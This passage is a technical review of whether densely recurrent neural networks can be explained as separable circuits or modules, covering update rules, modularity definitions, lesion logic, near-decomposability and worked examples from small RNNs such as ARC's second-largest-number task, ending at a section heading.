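# Whether dense recurrent neural networks can be explained as separable circuits

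## Recurrent networks, circuits and what counts as a separable part

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step it computes a new list of unit activities, called the hidden state, from the current input and the previous hidden state. Engineers used RNNs for most language tasks until they were replaced by the transformer, which relates all the words of a text to one another through attention. Neuroscientists use RNNs to model brain circuits, and some recent language models use modified forms of recurrence again.

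Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often look for a small set of components that carries out one computation, and explain that set by itself. In an RNN where nearly every unit connects to nearly every other, it is not obvious that such sets exist. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most of its methods were developed around transformers. They write that work on transformers left some problems unaddressed, including how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace causal effects from one update to the next.

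### The update rule and its unrolling

The simplest RNN follows one equation:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, a list of N numbers for a network of N units, and x(t) is the input at that step. The matrix U carries the input to the units. W is the recurrent weight matrix, an N-by-N table whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The nonlinear function φ acts on each unit separately. It is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Another matrix computes the output from the hidden state. Neuroscientists often prefer a continuous-time version. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), for example, uses one in which each unit decays towards zero while the same weighted sum drives it. In discrete steps,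 this mixes some of the old hidden state into the new one.

The feedback loop is easier to inspect when the network is unrolled, meaning drawn as a separate copy for each time step. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the result as a deep network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer.

In a simple recurrent network with three units, A, B and C, a unit's role depends on the time step. The connections from A to B, B to C and C to A have weight 1, the other six entries of W are zero, and φ is the identity function to keep the arithmetic simple. A value of 1 placed in A moves to B after one step, to C after two, and back to A after three. The weights are the same at every step, but A's activity represents a newly arrived signal at the start and a memory of that signal at step three. If a new input reaches A at step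 three, A holds both the new input and the memory.

Now fill in the six empty entries with weak connections: 0.1 from each unit to itself, and 0.2 backwards around the ring. The same starting value spreads like this:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

With only the ring, B and C would be at zero at step three. Adding side connections a tenth and a fifth as strong as the main ones raises them to 0.64 and 0.43, compared with 1.13 for A. A squashing φ would keep these values smaller, and how far feedback spreads a signal generally depends on the size of the weights. The number of routes also grows with the number of units and steps. The full three-unit network has nine routes between a given unit at the start and a given unit three steps later. A network of 256 units, the size Driscoll and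 her co-authors use in their main examples, has about 5 × 10²¹ routes between two given units ten steps apart. Most of these routes may carry almost no signal, but a diagram doesn't show which ones.

### From dense to diagonal recurrence

How much of this applies to a given network depends on how many entries of W are large enough to matter. Recurrence is dense when most of them are, and sparse when most are negligible. It is local when the units have positions, say on a game board, and each receives feedback only from its neighbours. It is diagonal when each unit feeds back only to itself.

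*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) gives equations for a continuous scale from diagonal to dense recurrence. In the diagonal case, the network multiplies each entry of the old state by its own number and adds the new input. In the block-diagonal case, small square matrices replace those numbers, one for each group of m units, so units mix freely within a group but not between groups. If one group contains the whole network, the recurrence is dense. Networks near the diagonal end are faster but less expressive. One dense layer can track a changing state, such as the running result of a long series of shuffles, whereas a linear diagonal network needs, in theory, more layers as the sequence grows.

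| Family | What feeds back to what | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | Every unit to every unit, through W | Dense, unless training or pruning empties W |
| LSTM and GRU | Every unit to every unit, partly through gates | Dense |
| Convolutional recurrent agents | Each board square to nearby squares | Local, sometimes with a board-wide shortcut |
| State-space language models | In Mamba, each state entry to itself | Diagonal; some successors block-diagonal or sparse |
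| Looped transformers | A whole block of layers to its own input | Dense within the block, over a few loops |

The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) are RNNs with gates that set how much of its old value each unit keeps. Each gate depends on the entire hidden state, so both architectures belong at the dense end, even though each LSTM memory cell also carries its own value forward separately.

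Convolutional recurrent layers are local in the sense that each filter covers only nearby positions, but this doesn't determine how entangled the computation is at a single position. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Its recurrent layers use 3×3 filters, so one application of a filter moves information by one square. The agent also pools its hidden state across the board and feeds the summary back in, which lets spatial information travel fast. At each square, the filters mix all 32 channels.

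State-space language models keep a running state instead of using a transformer's attention over the whole text. Mamba, the best known, has diagonal transition matrices, so the recurrence within a layer never carries a signal from one state entry to another. That mixing happens between layers. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes the later move to block-diagonal, sparse and other richer matrices.

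In a looped transformer, the recurrence runs through depth rather than through the text. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models in which one set of layers prepares the input, a shared block refines the hidden state two, four or eight times, and a last set of layers predicts the next token. The model adds the prepared input again before each pass through the shared block, much as U x(t) enters at every step of an RNN. The unrolled graph is short, but each pass is a full transformer computation.

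An architecture can allow dense recurrence without the trained network having it, so one has to check the trained weights. For a purely linear recurrence with fixed weights, density also depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates turns almost any full matrix into a diagonal one with complex entries, as *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) notes.

### Directions, components and rank

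Much of the argument about what counts as a part concerns directions in activity space rather than individual units. For a network with two units, this space is a plane with one unit's activity on each axis. The hidden state is a point on the plane, and a computation is a path that the point follows.

Suppose the network has to hold two quantities, p and q. It could store p in unit 1 and q in unit 2, or it could equally store (p + q)/√2 in unit 1 and (p − q)/√2 in unit 2. Both units then respond to both quantities, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The quantities are still separable, because p lies along the diagonal on which the two units rise together, and q lies along the diagonal on which one rises as the other falls. Each diagonal is a subspace, in this case a line through the origin. In a larger network, a subspace can also be a plane or a flat space of higher dimension.

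The result now depends heavily on what is removed. Setting unit 1 to zero makes both readouts wrong: the readout for p returns (p − q)/2, and the readout for q returns (q − p)/2. Removing the activity along the first diagonal instead eliminates p and preserves q exactly.

Candidate directions are usually found with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the recorded activity varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. If p varies widely and q barely varies, the first component will lie close to p's diagonal. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) stress in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* that every unit has some weight in every component, so the method by itself does not sort units into groups. It also ranks directions by variance, so q may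 rank low even if it determines the behaviour.

The rank of a weight matrix W is the number of independent directions along which W can drive activity. If all four entries of a two-unit W equal ½, for example, the product W h lies on the first diagonal for any state h. This matrix keeps p and erases q, so it has rank one, even though every entry is large and the recurrence is as dense as it can be. A full weight matrix therefore does not by itself rule out a short description. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, splits any W into a sum of rank-one pieces, called connectivity modes, and orders them by strength.

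A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents, often as a direction. Barez and colleagues also require the direction to be causally relevant to behaviour, and they warn that it may be only one of several internal representations of the same property. Superposition, a separate complication, means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If three features lie 120 degrees apart in the two-unit plane, a readout aligned with any one of them also picks up minus one half of each of the others. Units under superposition respond to several features, but mixed units do not imply superposition, since the p and q network has them without it.

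### Circuits and modules

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a stated computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation graph. To test a circuit, one runs it while holding everything outside it at constant values, commonly zero or the average. Barez and colleagues add that the graph must have no cycles. An RNN's graph has cycles, so it must first be unrolled, after which the natural components are units at particular time steps. A circuit may then include unit A at step one and leave it out at step three. Counting a unit as in or out for the whole sequence instead gives a shorter description, but combines whatever jobs the unit does at different steps.

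A module is a circuit that one can describe, remove or alter largely independently of the rest of the network. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, draw four conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind and its later refinements. A module carries out a sub-function of some larger function; it responds only to certain inputs; damage to it leaves other modules working; and it has restricted access to information outside itself. The last two are the hardest to meet in a densely recurrent network. One can often identify a circuit in a dense RNN by listing the units and weights that matter most for some output, even when they are not independent of the rest of the network.

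Modules can be made up of weights as well as units. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for modules among the weights and treat units as mere wires, because two computations can pass through the same units using different connections. In an LSTM, for example, the input and the hidden state reach the same gate through separate weights.

### Four claims that go under one name

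Authors who call a network modular may mean any of four things.

A network can be separable in its wiring, meaning that its units form groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. The usual score, Q, adds up how far the connections inside the groups exceed what chance would give. For two equal, fully connected groups joined by a fraction p of the possible links, Béna and Goodman give Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which is 0.5 with no links between the groups, about 0.41 with a tenth of them and 0 with all of them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q on both the recurrent weights and the correlations between the units' activities, but only the first score measures separation in the wiring.

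A network can also have unit-level modularity, meaning that different units do different jobs. The usual evidence is clusters of units with similar activity. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) caution that these clusters can appear or disappear as the input changes. They reserve the term "anatomical modularity" for clusters whose units are also strongly connected to each other and grouped together in space.

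The claim may instead be that different subspaces do different jobs, whatever the individual units do. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes three nested kinds of modularity. Each requires a change of coordinates after which one block of coordinates serves task A, another serves task B and a remainder holds everything else. The modularity is unit-level if reordering the units is enough, orthogonal if it takes a rotation, as with p and q, and linear if it takes a more general linear map, which may skew the axes within a set limit. Unit-level modularity therefore implies subspace modularity, but not the reverse.

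The fourth claim is about dynamics. Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as a recurring pattern of activity that implements a specific computation, such as an attractor, a set of states to which activity returns after a small disturbance. They find motifs by holding the input constant and solving for fixed points, the states that the update rule leaves unchanged. The same weights may therefore produce different motifs when the input changes. Tasks can also share a motif, which makes them harder to treat as independent. If five tasks store a direction in one ring-shaped attractor, the memory is a distinct step in the explanation of each task, but a lesion to the ring should not be expected to harm only one of them.

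Separability into units entails separability into subspaces, but none of these claims otherwise entails another. For example, a network could have two clusters of wiring that each do half of every task, or two motifs that use the same units and the same directions at different moments.

### What a lesion can establish

The main test for the unit and subspace claims is ablation, also called lesioning, in which researchers set a unit, direction or connection to zero or another fixed value and see what fails. In an RNN, they must also choose the time steps at which to do this. Ablating a unit at every step removes everything it contributes over time, while ablating it at a single step removes only what it held at that step, though the effects carry over to later steps. In both cases, the remaining units receive feedback that may never have occurred in training, so a failure can result from this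 unfamiliar feedback as well as from losing the ablated part.

If a lesion ruins task A and spares task B, A may just be the harder task and fail first under any damage. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs A and spares B, and a second does the reverse. The idea comes from neurology. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The article also reports the old objection that the inference depends on assuming the modularity it is supposed to reveal.

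*Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separable components. Suppose every unit supports both tasks, but one half of the units supplies 60 per cent of the support for A and 40 per cent of that for B, the other half supplies the reverse, and a task fails once its support drops below 50 per cent. Removing either half then makes one task fail and spares the other. This is a complete double dissociation, although no unit belongs to one task alone. Graded damage would reveal the overlap here, because the spared task loses support well before it fails. A missing dissociation can also mislead, because lesions to single units in the p and q network would suggest one indivisible mechanism.

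Even a genuine dissociation shows only where a function is located. We can know that task A depends on a certain plane in activity space without knowing how the network performs A within that plane, or what it will do on an unfamiliar input. Most interpretability methods are built on the assumption that there are parts to find. For dense RNNs, we therefore need to establish which of the four claims (clustered wiring, specialised units, specialised subspaces, reusable motifs) hold, for which networks, and whether the claims that hold are enough to explain the network's behaviour.

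## Mathematical arguments about feedback and separability

A scientist can often study the parts of a system one at a time if they affect each other only weakly. Simon (1962) formalized this assumption in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if its variables fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. When the variables are listed group by group, the large entries of the interaction matrix all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

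### Near-decomposability

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Simon's diagram shows eight cubicles in three rooms, so an observer needs eight thermometers at the start but only three once the temperature within each room has evened out.

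In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door, but not on how the temperature varies between the cubicles there. The theorem behind this comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which represents a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. The theorem does not guarantee independence in the long run, since all the rooms end up at the same temperature unless the walls between them insulate perfectly.

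Simon conceded that near-decomposability holds for "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable". He nevertheless thought it common in nature, because complex systems evolve much faster when they can form out of stable smaller assemblies. He compared two watchmakers who build 1,000-part watches and have a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. One builds his watches from stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, and he finishes about 4,000 times faster than the other, whose unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down. It is hard to see how this argument would apply to a dense RNN, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't require stable intermediate pieces.

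### Weak connections with strong effects

Feedback also lets small effects accumulate. Take a linear network, in which φ is the identity, and hold its input constant until the hidden state stops changing. If u is the input as it arrives at the units, the resting state satisfies h = W h + u, and therefore

h = (I − W)⁻¹ u

where I is the identity matrix. When feedback dies away over time, this inverse equals the sum I + W + W² + W³ + …, which adds up the direct effect of the input, its effect after one pass through the connections, its effect after two passes, and so on.

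Now take two units, each with a connection of weight 0.05 to the other. If neither has a connection to itself, an input of 1 to the first unit raises its activity by almost exactly 1 and raises the second unit's by 0.05. The second unit moves 5 per cent as much as the first. Next, give each unit a self-connection of 0.9 and leave the cross-connections alone:

(I − W)⁻¹ = [[13.3, 6.7], [6.7, 13.3]]

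The same input now raises the first unit by 13.3 and the second by 6.7, half as much. Yet the cross-weights are only one eighteenth of the self-weights, so someone looking at W would probably describe two nearly separate parts.

For a self-weight a and a cross-weight c, the ratio of the two responses is c/(1 − a). The effect of a cross-weight therefore depends on its size relative to 1 − a, the fraction of its activity that a unit loses at each step. With a self-weight of 0.99, a cross-weight of only 0.005, about 200 times smaller, again gives 50 per cent. A linear unit needs a self-weight near 1 to retain information for long, so weak connections matter most between the units that retain it longest.

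The influence takes time to build up. With self-weights of 0.9 and a constant input to unit 1, the responses develop as follows:

| Steps since the input began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 relative to unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 20 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 50 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 47% |
| At rest | 13.3 | 6.7 | 50% |

This is still consistent with Simon's account of the short run. Treating the two units as separate would be a tolerable approximation for a task of five steps but a bad one for a task of fifty. Whether a recurrent network has separable parts can therefore depend on how long it runs.

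Strong connections can also have weak effects. Suppose unit 1 excites unit 2 with weight 0.5 and unit 3 with weight 1, and unit 3 inhibits unit 2 with weight −0.5. At rest, the direct route and the route through unit 3 cancel, so unit 1 has no effect on unit 2. A score such as Q, computed from the sizes of the weights, can therefore miss influence between parts of a network or indicate influence where there is none.

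### Dependence in one direction

If block A sends connections to block B but receives none back, A is separable in the sense that it can be predicted exactly without B, however much feedback there is within each block. A's next state depends only on its own current state and input, so this holds for any nonlinearity and any number of steps. In the two-unit example, deleting the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 changes the response matrix to [[10, 0], [5, 10]]. An input to unit 1 still moves unit 2 half as much as it moves unit 1, but an input to unit 2 no longer affects unit 1.

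B depends on A, but once we know how A behaves, we can treat A's activity as one more input to B. Damage to B spares A, while damage to A may disrupt both. A lesion study would therefore show no double dissociation, even though A is as separable as a part of a network can be.

In a densely connected network, the connections between blocks of units are unlikely to be exactly zero, but near-zeros are good enough if they are small compared with 1 − a. In the example, a return connection of 0.001 would let an input to unit 2 move unit 1 by 1 per cent as much as it moves unit 2. One-way dependence is easy to find between blocks of directions, rather than blocks of units, at least in linear networks. The Schur decomposition, a standard result, rotates the activity space of any linear recurrence so that the new directions form a cascade. Each direction, or in some cases each pair, receives feedback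 only from itself and from those earlier in the cascade. Because every linear recurrence has such a cascade, we learn little from finding one about how a particular network organises its task.

### Coordinates and activation functions

The hidden state of a linear RNN can be transformed even more freely. For any invertible matrix P, we can replace the hidden state h with P h, W with P W P⁻¹, U with P U and the output matrix C with C P⁻¹. The new network gives exactly the same outputs for every input sequence, although its units may respond to completely different things. The input-output behaviour of a linear RNN therefore doesn't determine what each of its units does.

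If we describe the two-unit network by the sum and difference of its activities, it becomes two uncoupled units with self-weights of 0.95 and 0.85. So the same network in which input to one unit moved the other unit half as much as the first is also a network of two independent parts. The more useful description depends on the task. If one signal arrives at unit 1 and another at unit 2, each signal drives both the sum and the difference, so the new coordinates don't separate the signals.

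Nonlinear units remove most of this freedom. The rewritten network is of the same type only if applying P and then φ gives the same result as applying φ and then P.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Doubling a number before or after this operation gives the same result, so the units of a ReLU network can be rescaled by positive factors, and they can also be reordered. They cannot be mixed by adding their values together, because the order of addition and rectification matters. If two units receive 1 and −1, adding and then rectifying gives 0, while rectifying and then adding gives 1.

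Units with a tanh activation can be reordered, and their signs can be flipped because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). They cannot be rescaled, because tanh always levels off at 1. They cannot be mixed either, because the activities of two strongly driven units add up to nearly 2, which no single tanh unit can reach.

These restrictions apply to exact equivalence over all possible states. If all the units in a ReLU network stay above zero on the inputs it receives, the network is linear on those inputs and permits many more changes of coordinates there.

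This affects how to read the hierarchy of Saha and colleagues, who look for separate subspaces by reordering, rotating or more generally transforming the hidden state. Reordering gives an equivalent network, but rotating the state of a tanh network gives only a new description of it, because the nonlinearity no longer acts on each coordinate separately. Two subspaces may then interact even when no weights connect them. In the earlier example, two units store p along one diagonal and q along the other. Passing this state through tanh, with no other change, multiplies a small p by 1 − tanh²(q/√2). This shrinks p by half a per cent when q is 0.1 and by 37 per cent when q is 1. Although p and q lie at right angles and share no connections, they use the same units, and a large q pushes those units into the flatter part of their range.

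### Why tanh networks may mix their units

The same calculation suggests why tanh networks might end up with mixed units. For small activities, tanh is almost the identity: tanh(0.1) is 0.0997. A network that stays in this range is nearly linear, so it can rotate its internal code with almost no loss in performance. The usual penalties on squared weights or squared activities do not change under rotation either. Training therefore does little to favour a code that lines up with individual units, and only a negligible fraction of rotations produce one. ReLU bends exactly at zero, so the nonlinearity affects a rotated code as soon as a unit switches off. Saha and colleagues did find more specialised units with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, than with tanh.

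This argument is only a heuristic. A network that stores a choice by settling into one of two stable states has to use the curved part of tanh, where rotation no longer leaves the loss nearly unchanged. Penalties on absolute rather than squared activity would favour some directions over others, and the learning algorithm or the initial weights might too. The argument also doesn't show that a ReLU network will separate its variables, which would require knowing when separation gives a lower loss.

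### Which inputs favour separate units

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, answer this for a network that has to encode several variables efficiently. Their basic model is linear and has no recurrence. It must reconstruct the variables perfectly with nonnegative unit activity, while minimizing the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. They call the code modular if each unit depends on at most one variable, which is unit-level modularity.

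The argument depends on the constant offset that each unit needs to stay above zero. Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1, average zero and are uncorrelated. A unit that encodes either one alone needs an offset of 1, so two such units have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If a single unit instead encodes their sum, its offset depends on the sum's lowest value. If both variables are sometimes −1 together, the offset is 2 and the penalty is 4, so separate units have the lower penalty. If the sum's lowest value is −1.2, the penalty is 1.44 and mixing has the lower penalty. The remaining activity penalties cancel. The two options are equal when the mixed unit's offset is √2, or about 1.41, regardless of how often the extreme combination occurs.

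The full theorem applies a test of this kind to every weighted combination of the variables, with a correction for correlations. If even one combination fails, the most efficient code contains mixed units. Equivalently, one can compute an ellipse from the variables' minimum values and correlations, then stretch a rubber band around the data points. The most efficient code is modular exactly when the band encloses the ellipse. In one demonstration, removing a single data point turned a modular code into a mixed one. Earlier work had shown that statistically independent variables lead to modular codes. Dorrell and colleagues show that correlated variables do too, provided that all the extreme combinations of their values occur.

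Dorrell and colleagues then extend the idea to RNNs with an unrestricted recurrent weight matrix, although the weight penalty discourages connections that the task does not need. In the simplest case, a linear RNN has to generate two cosine waves. If one frequency is twice the other, the fast wave is at its maximum whenever the slow one is at its minimum, since cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1. The two are therefore never at −1 together, and they prove that the optimal code mixes the waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the code should separate them. ReLU networks trained to turn pulses into pairs of waves followed the same pattern, as did ReLU networks trained to imitate randomly initialised tanh networks. In the imitation task, correlations between the imitated units barely reduced modularity, but removing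 the extreme combinations destroyed it.

In a navigation task, the result was sensitive to rare cases. Linear RNNs moved through simulated rooms and output both their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always at one of two fixed places. Units for position and units for reward stayed separate as the share of fixed-reward rooms grew, and mixed only when every room had fixed reward places. The result was this sensitive partly because reconstruction had to be perfect. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the optimal code ignored very improbable combinations.

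The proofs do not cover nonlinear networks, where the evidence is a qualitative match in trained examples. They also require nonnegative activity. Tanh units can go below zero and need no offset, so this argument gives no reason to expect them to specialise. That conclusion agrees with the rotation heuristic.

Dorrell and colleagues also warn that some reports of mixed selectivity may reflect a variable that the analyst left out. They trained a linear RNN to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit came to encode only one object. When they analysed the units using the positions of only two objects, the units that encoded the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two.

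Training also does not necessarily find the most efficient code. In a standard context-dependent task, a stimulus has both a motion and a colour, and a context signal determines which one to report. Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex during this task show highly mixed units and no apparent modules. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) reviews how artificial networks solve the task. If a feed-forward network starts with large output weights, training effectively changes only those weights, so the input weights keep their random initial values and the hidden units respond to random mixtures of the inputs. In other training regimes, the hidden connections acquire structure, and the details of training determine whether this produces specialised units. The review describes recurrent networks in similar terms. Two networks can therefore perform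 the same task equally well but differ in whether their units are modular.

### A solvable model of many tasks in one network

A network may also have to support many tasks with the same weights. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, construct such a network by hand to analyse it mathematically. A "task" here is a simple pattern of activity that runs without external input, such as a steady oscillation or a choice between two stable states. Each task has its own low-rank weight matrix, and W is the sum of these matrices, each multiplied by its task's strength. The vectors that make up each matrix have random Gaussian entries that are independent between tasks. Every unit takes part in every task, so the recurrence is dense, but in a large network the subspaces of different tasks are almost at right angles.

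By the standards set out earlier, the tasks are separable into subspaces but not into units. They would run independently in a linear network with exactly perpendicular subspaces, but they interact when the units saturate. Marschall and colleagues combined an oscillation with a two-state memory, each of which worked on its own. In the combined network, the oscillation, which was the stronger task here, continued almost unchanged, while activity in the memory's subspace first moved towards one of its stable states and then decayed to zero.

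The tasks interfere because they share what the paper calls a gain factor, the average slope of the units' activation function. More activity in any subspace pushes units into the flatter part of their range, which lowers the gain for the other subspaces, just as a large q reduced p. Activity in the strongest task's subspace grows until the gain is just enough to sustain it, which is too little for any weaker task. In one simulation, the two tasks had strengths of 2.2 and 2 and were otherwise equally self-sustaining. Once the gain had fallen to the level that kept the first task steady, the second had only 2/2.2, or 91 per cent, of the feedback it needed, so it died out. A lesion to the winning task's subspace should therefore bring the losing task back, whereas most lesion studies look for functions that disappear.

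Interference takes another form when the number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of units. Each pair of tasks overlaps only slightly, but the overlaps add up to noise. As Marschall and colleagues added tasks, activity in the dominant task's subspace fell gradually and then suddenly, after which no task dominated and the network fluctuated irregularly. Every task remained in this state as a weak, noisy, linear version of itself. But linear dynamics cannot support a stable oscillation or a two-state memory, so none of the tasks worked properly.

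A modest increase in one task's strength is enough to restore that task. Each weight needs only a small change, which shrinks relative to the weight as the network grows. Just above the threshold, single units still fluctuate irregularly, but the selected task's variables are almost free of noise because the fluctuations average out across units. Someone who recorded one unit at a time would therefore see a much less orderly computation than someone who looked at the right subspace. Increasing the task's strength further suppresses the irregular fluctuations as well.

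The model also predicts that recorded brain activity will occupy few dimensions while an animal performs one behaviour. The number of dimensions should grow as a recording includes more kinds of behaviour, up to roughly the number of behaviours times the dimensions of each. The tuning of individual neurons should also change from one behaviour to the next.

Several of these results depend on how the model is constructed. Marschall and colleagues argue that only one task can dominate because the Gaussian vectors give the whole network a single gain. Networks with several populations of units could have several gains and run more than one task at once. The model also excludes dynamics shared between tasks, but Driscoll and her co-authors found that trained networks reuse dynamical motifs.

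The public reviews of *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* raise further doubts. One reviewer points out that each two-dimensional task needs four vectors, so a network of N units has room for at most N/4 tasks with linearly independent vectors. The simulations go up to N tasks, and it is unclear how much of the interference at that point comes from overlapping vectors rather than from the shared gain. Trained networks can also switch tasks through their inputs, but the model did not do this with the one input direction the paper tested. Another reviewer objects that the paper calls the irregular activity chaotic without demonstrating chaos. The theory also describes networks that have settled into a steady pattern, while most trained RNNs perform short tasks with changing inputs. Such a task may end before another task's activity grows enough to interfere.

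## Attempts to explain very small recurrent networks completely

An RNN with a few hundred weights is small enough to inspect every connection. If any densely recurrent network can be fully explained, one this small should be. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on predicting the behaviour of AI systems from their internals, published a collection of small networks called *AlgZoo* as a challenge. It contains RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one RNN with 32 parameters. It also put substantial effort into explaining an RNN with 432 parameters, but failed.

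Both RNNs read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 4, 6, 2, 1, the correct answer is the first position. Each network has one layer of ReLU units and a recurrent weight matrix in which every unit may connect to every other. After the last number, the network computes a score called a logit for each position and outputs the position with the highest logit. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, so each number is as likely to be negative as positive.

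### Accuracy estimates as explanations

ARC equates explaining a network with producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is a prediction of its accuracy deduced from the weights without running the network on samples. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, we can guess before any analysis that it is right 10 per cent of the time. ARC therefore uses two ways to tell good estimates from bad ones.

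The more practical one compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs on random sequences take about 3 million. These runs typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, and a mechanistic estimate using the same amount of computation has to do at least as well. An estimate could be close by luck for a single network, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

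The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's behaviour remains a coincidence after the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or 1 bit, so the 256 possible inputs give 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Checking this takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

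An explanation counts as complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A lookup table can therefore be a complete explanation of a network that has memorised its answers, but not of one that uses a shorter rule. The accounting involves judgement about what to count as a coincidence, and ARC conceded in a discussion of the method that much of it remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

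### A two-unit network built by hand

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has two units and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to build a version by hand that is always right:

- input weights: (+1, −1)
- recurrent weights: [[−1, 1], [1, −1]]
- output weights: [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

For the input (3, 1), the first number produces the weighted inputs 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into the hidden state (3, 0). At the next step, the recurrent weights contribute (−3, 3) and the second number contributes (1, −1). The sum is (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

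The network also works for every other pair of numbers. Let d be the activity of the first unit minus that of the second. After the first step, d equals the first number. At the next step, the network subtracts this value from the second number, so d becomes the second number minus the first. The logits are d and −d. The network therefore computes a single quantity, but it needs two units because a ReLU unit cannot hold a negative number. One unit holds d when it is positive, and the other holds −d when d is negative. The recurrent matrix has rank one, although none of its entries is zero.

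Suppose someone who doesn't know this deletes the second unit. When the first number is larger, the first unit ends at zero, so both logits are zero and the network gives no answer. The same happens when both numbers are negative, even if the second is larger. For independent Gaussian inputs, the logits tie in 5/8 of cases. The network is correct in the remaining 3/8, when the second number is positive and larger than the first.

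The time step matters too:

| Lesion | Correct | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit, after the last number only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second unit, after the first number only | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Second unit, throughout | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |
| First unit, throughout | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |

After the first number, the second unit stores how far below zero that number was. After the last number, it signals that the first number was larger. Lesioning the unit at the earlier step removes the stored value, which matters only when the first number is negative and the second lies between it and zero. Lesioning it at the later step removes the signal. Lesioning it throughout removes both functions, and no one would guess either from a list of the cases that fail.

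Deleting the first unit instead leaves the network correct only when the second number is negative and smaller than the first. The other lesion ruins those cases and spares the ones in which the second number is positive and larger, so the two lesions produce a perfect double dissociation. The network has only one variable, and it needs both units in the remaining quarter of cases, when the numbers have the same sign and the second is closer to zero. But a researcher could reasonably conclude from the dissociation that it has a separate module for each of the other two kinds of case.

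### The trained two-unit network

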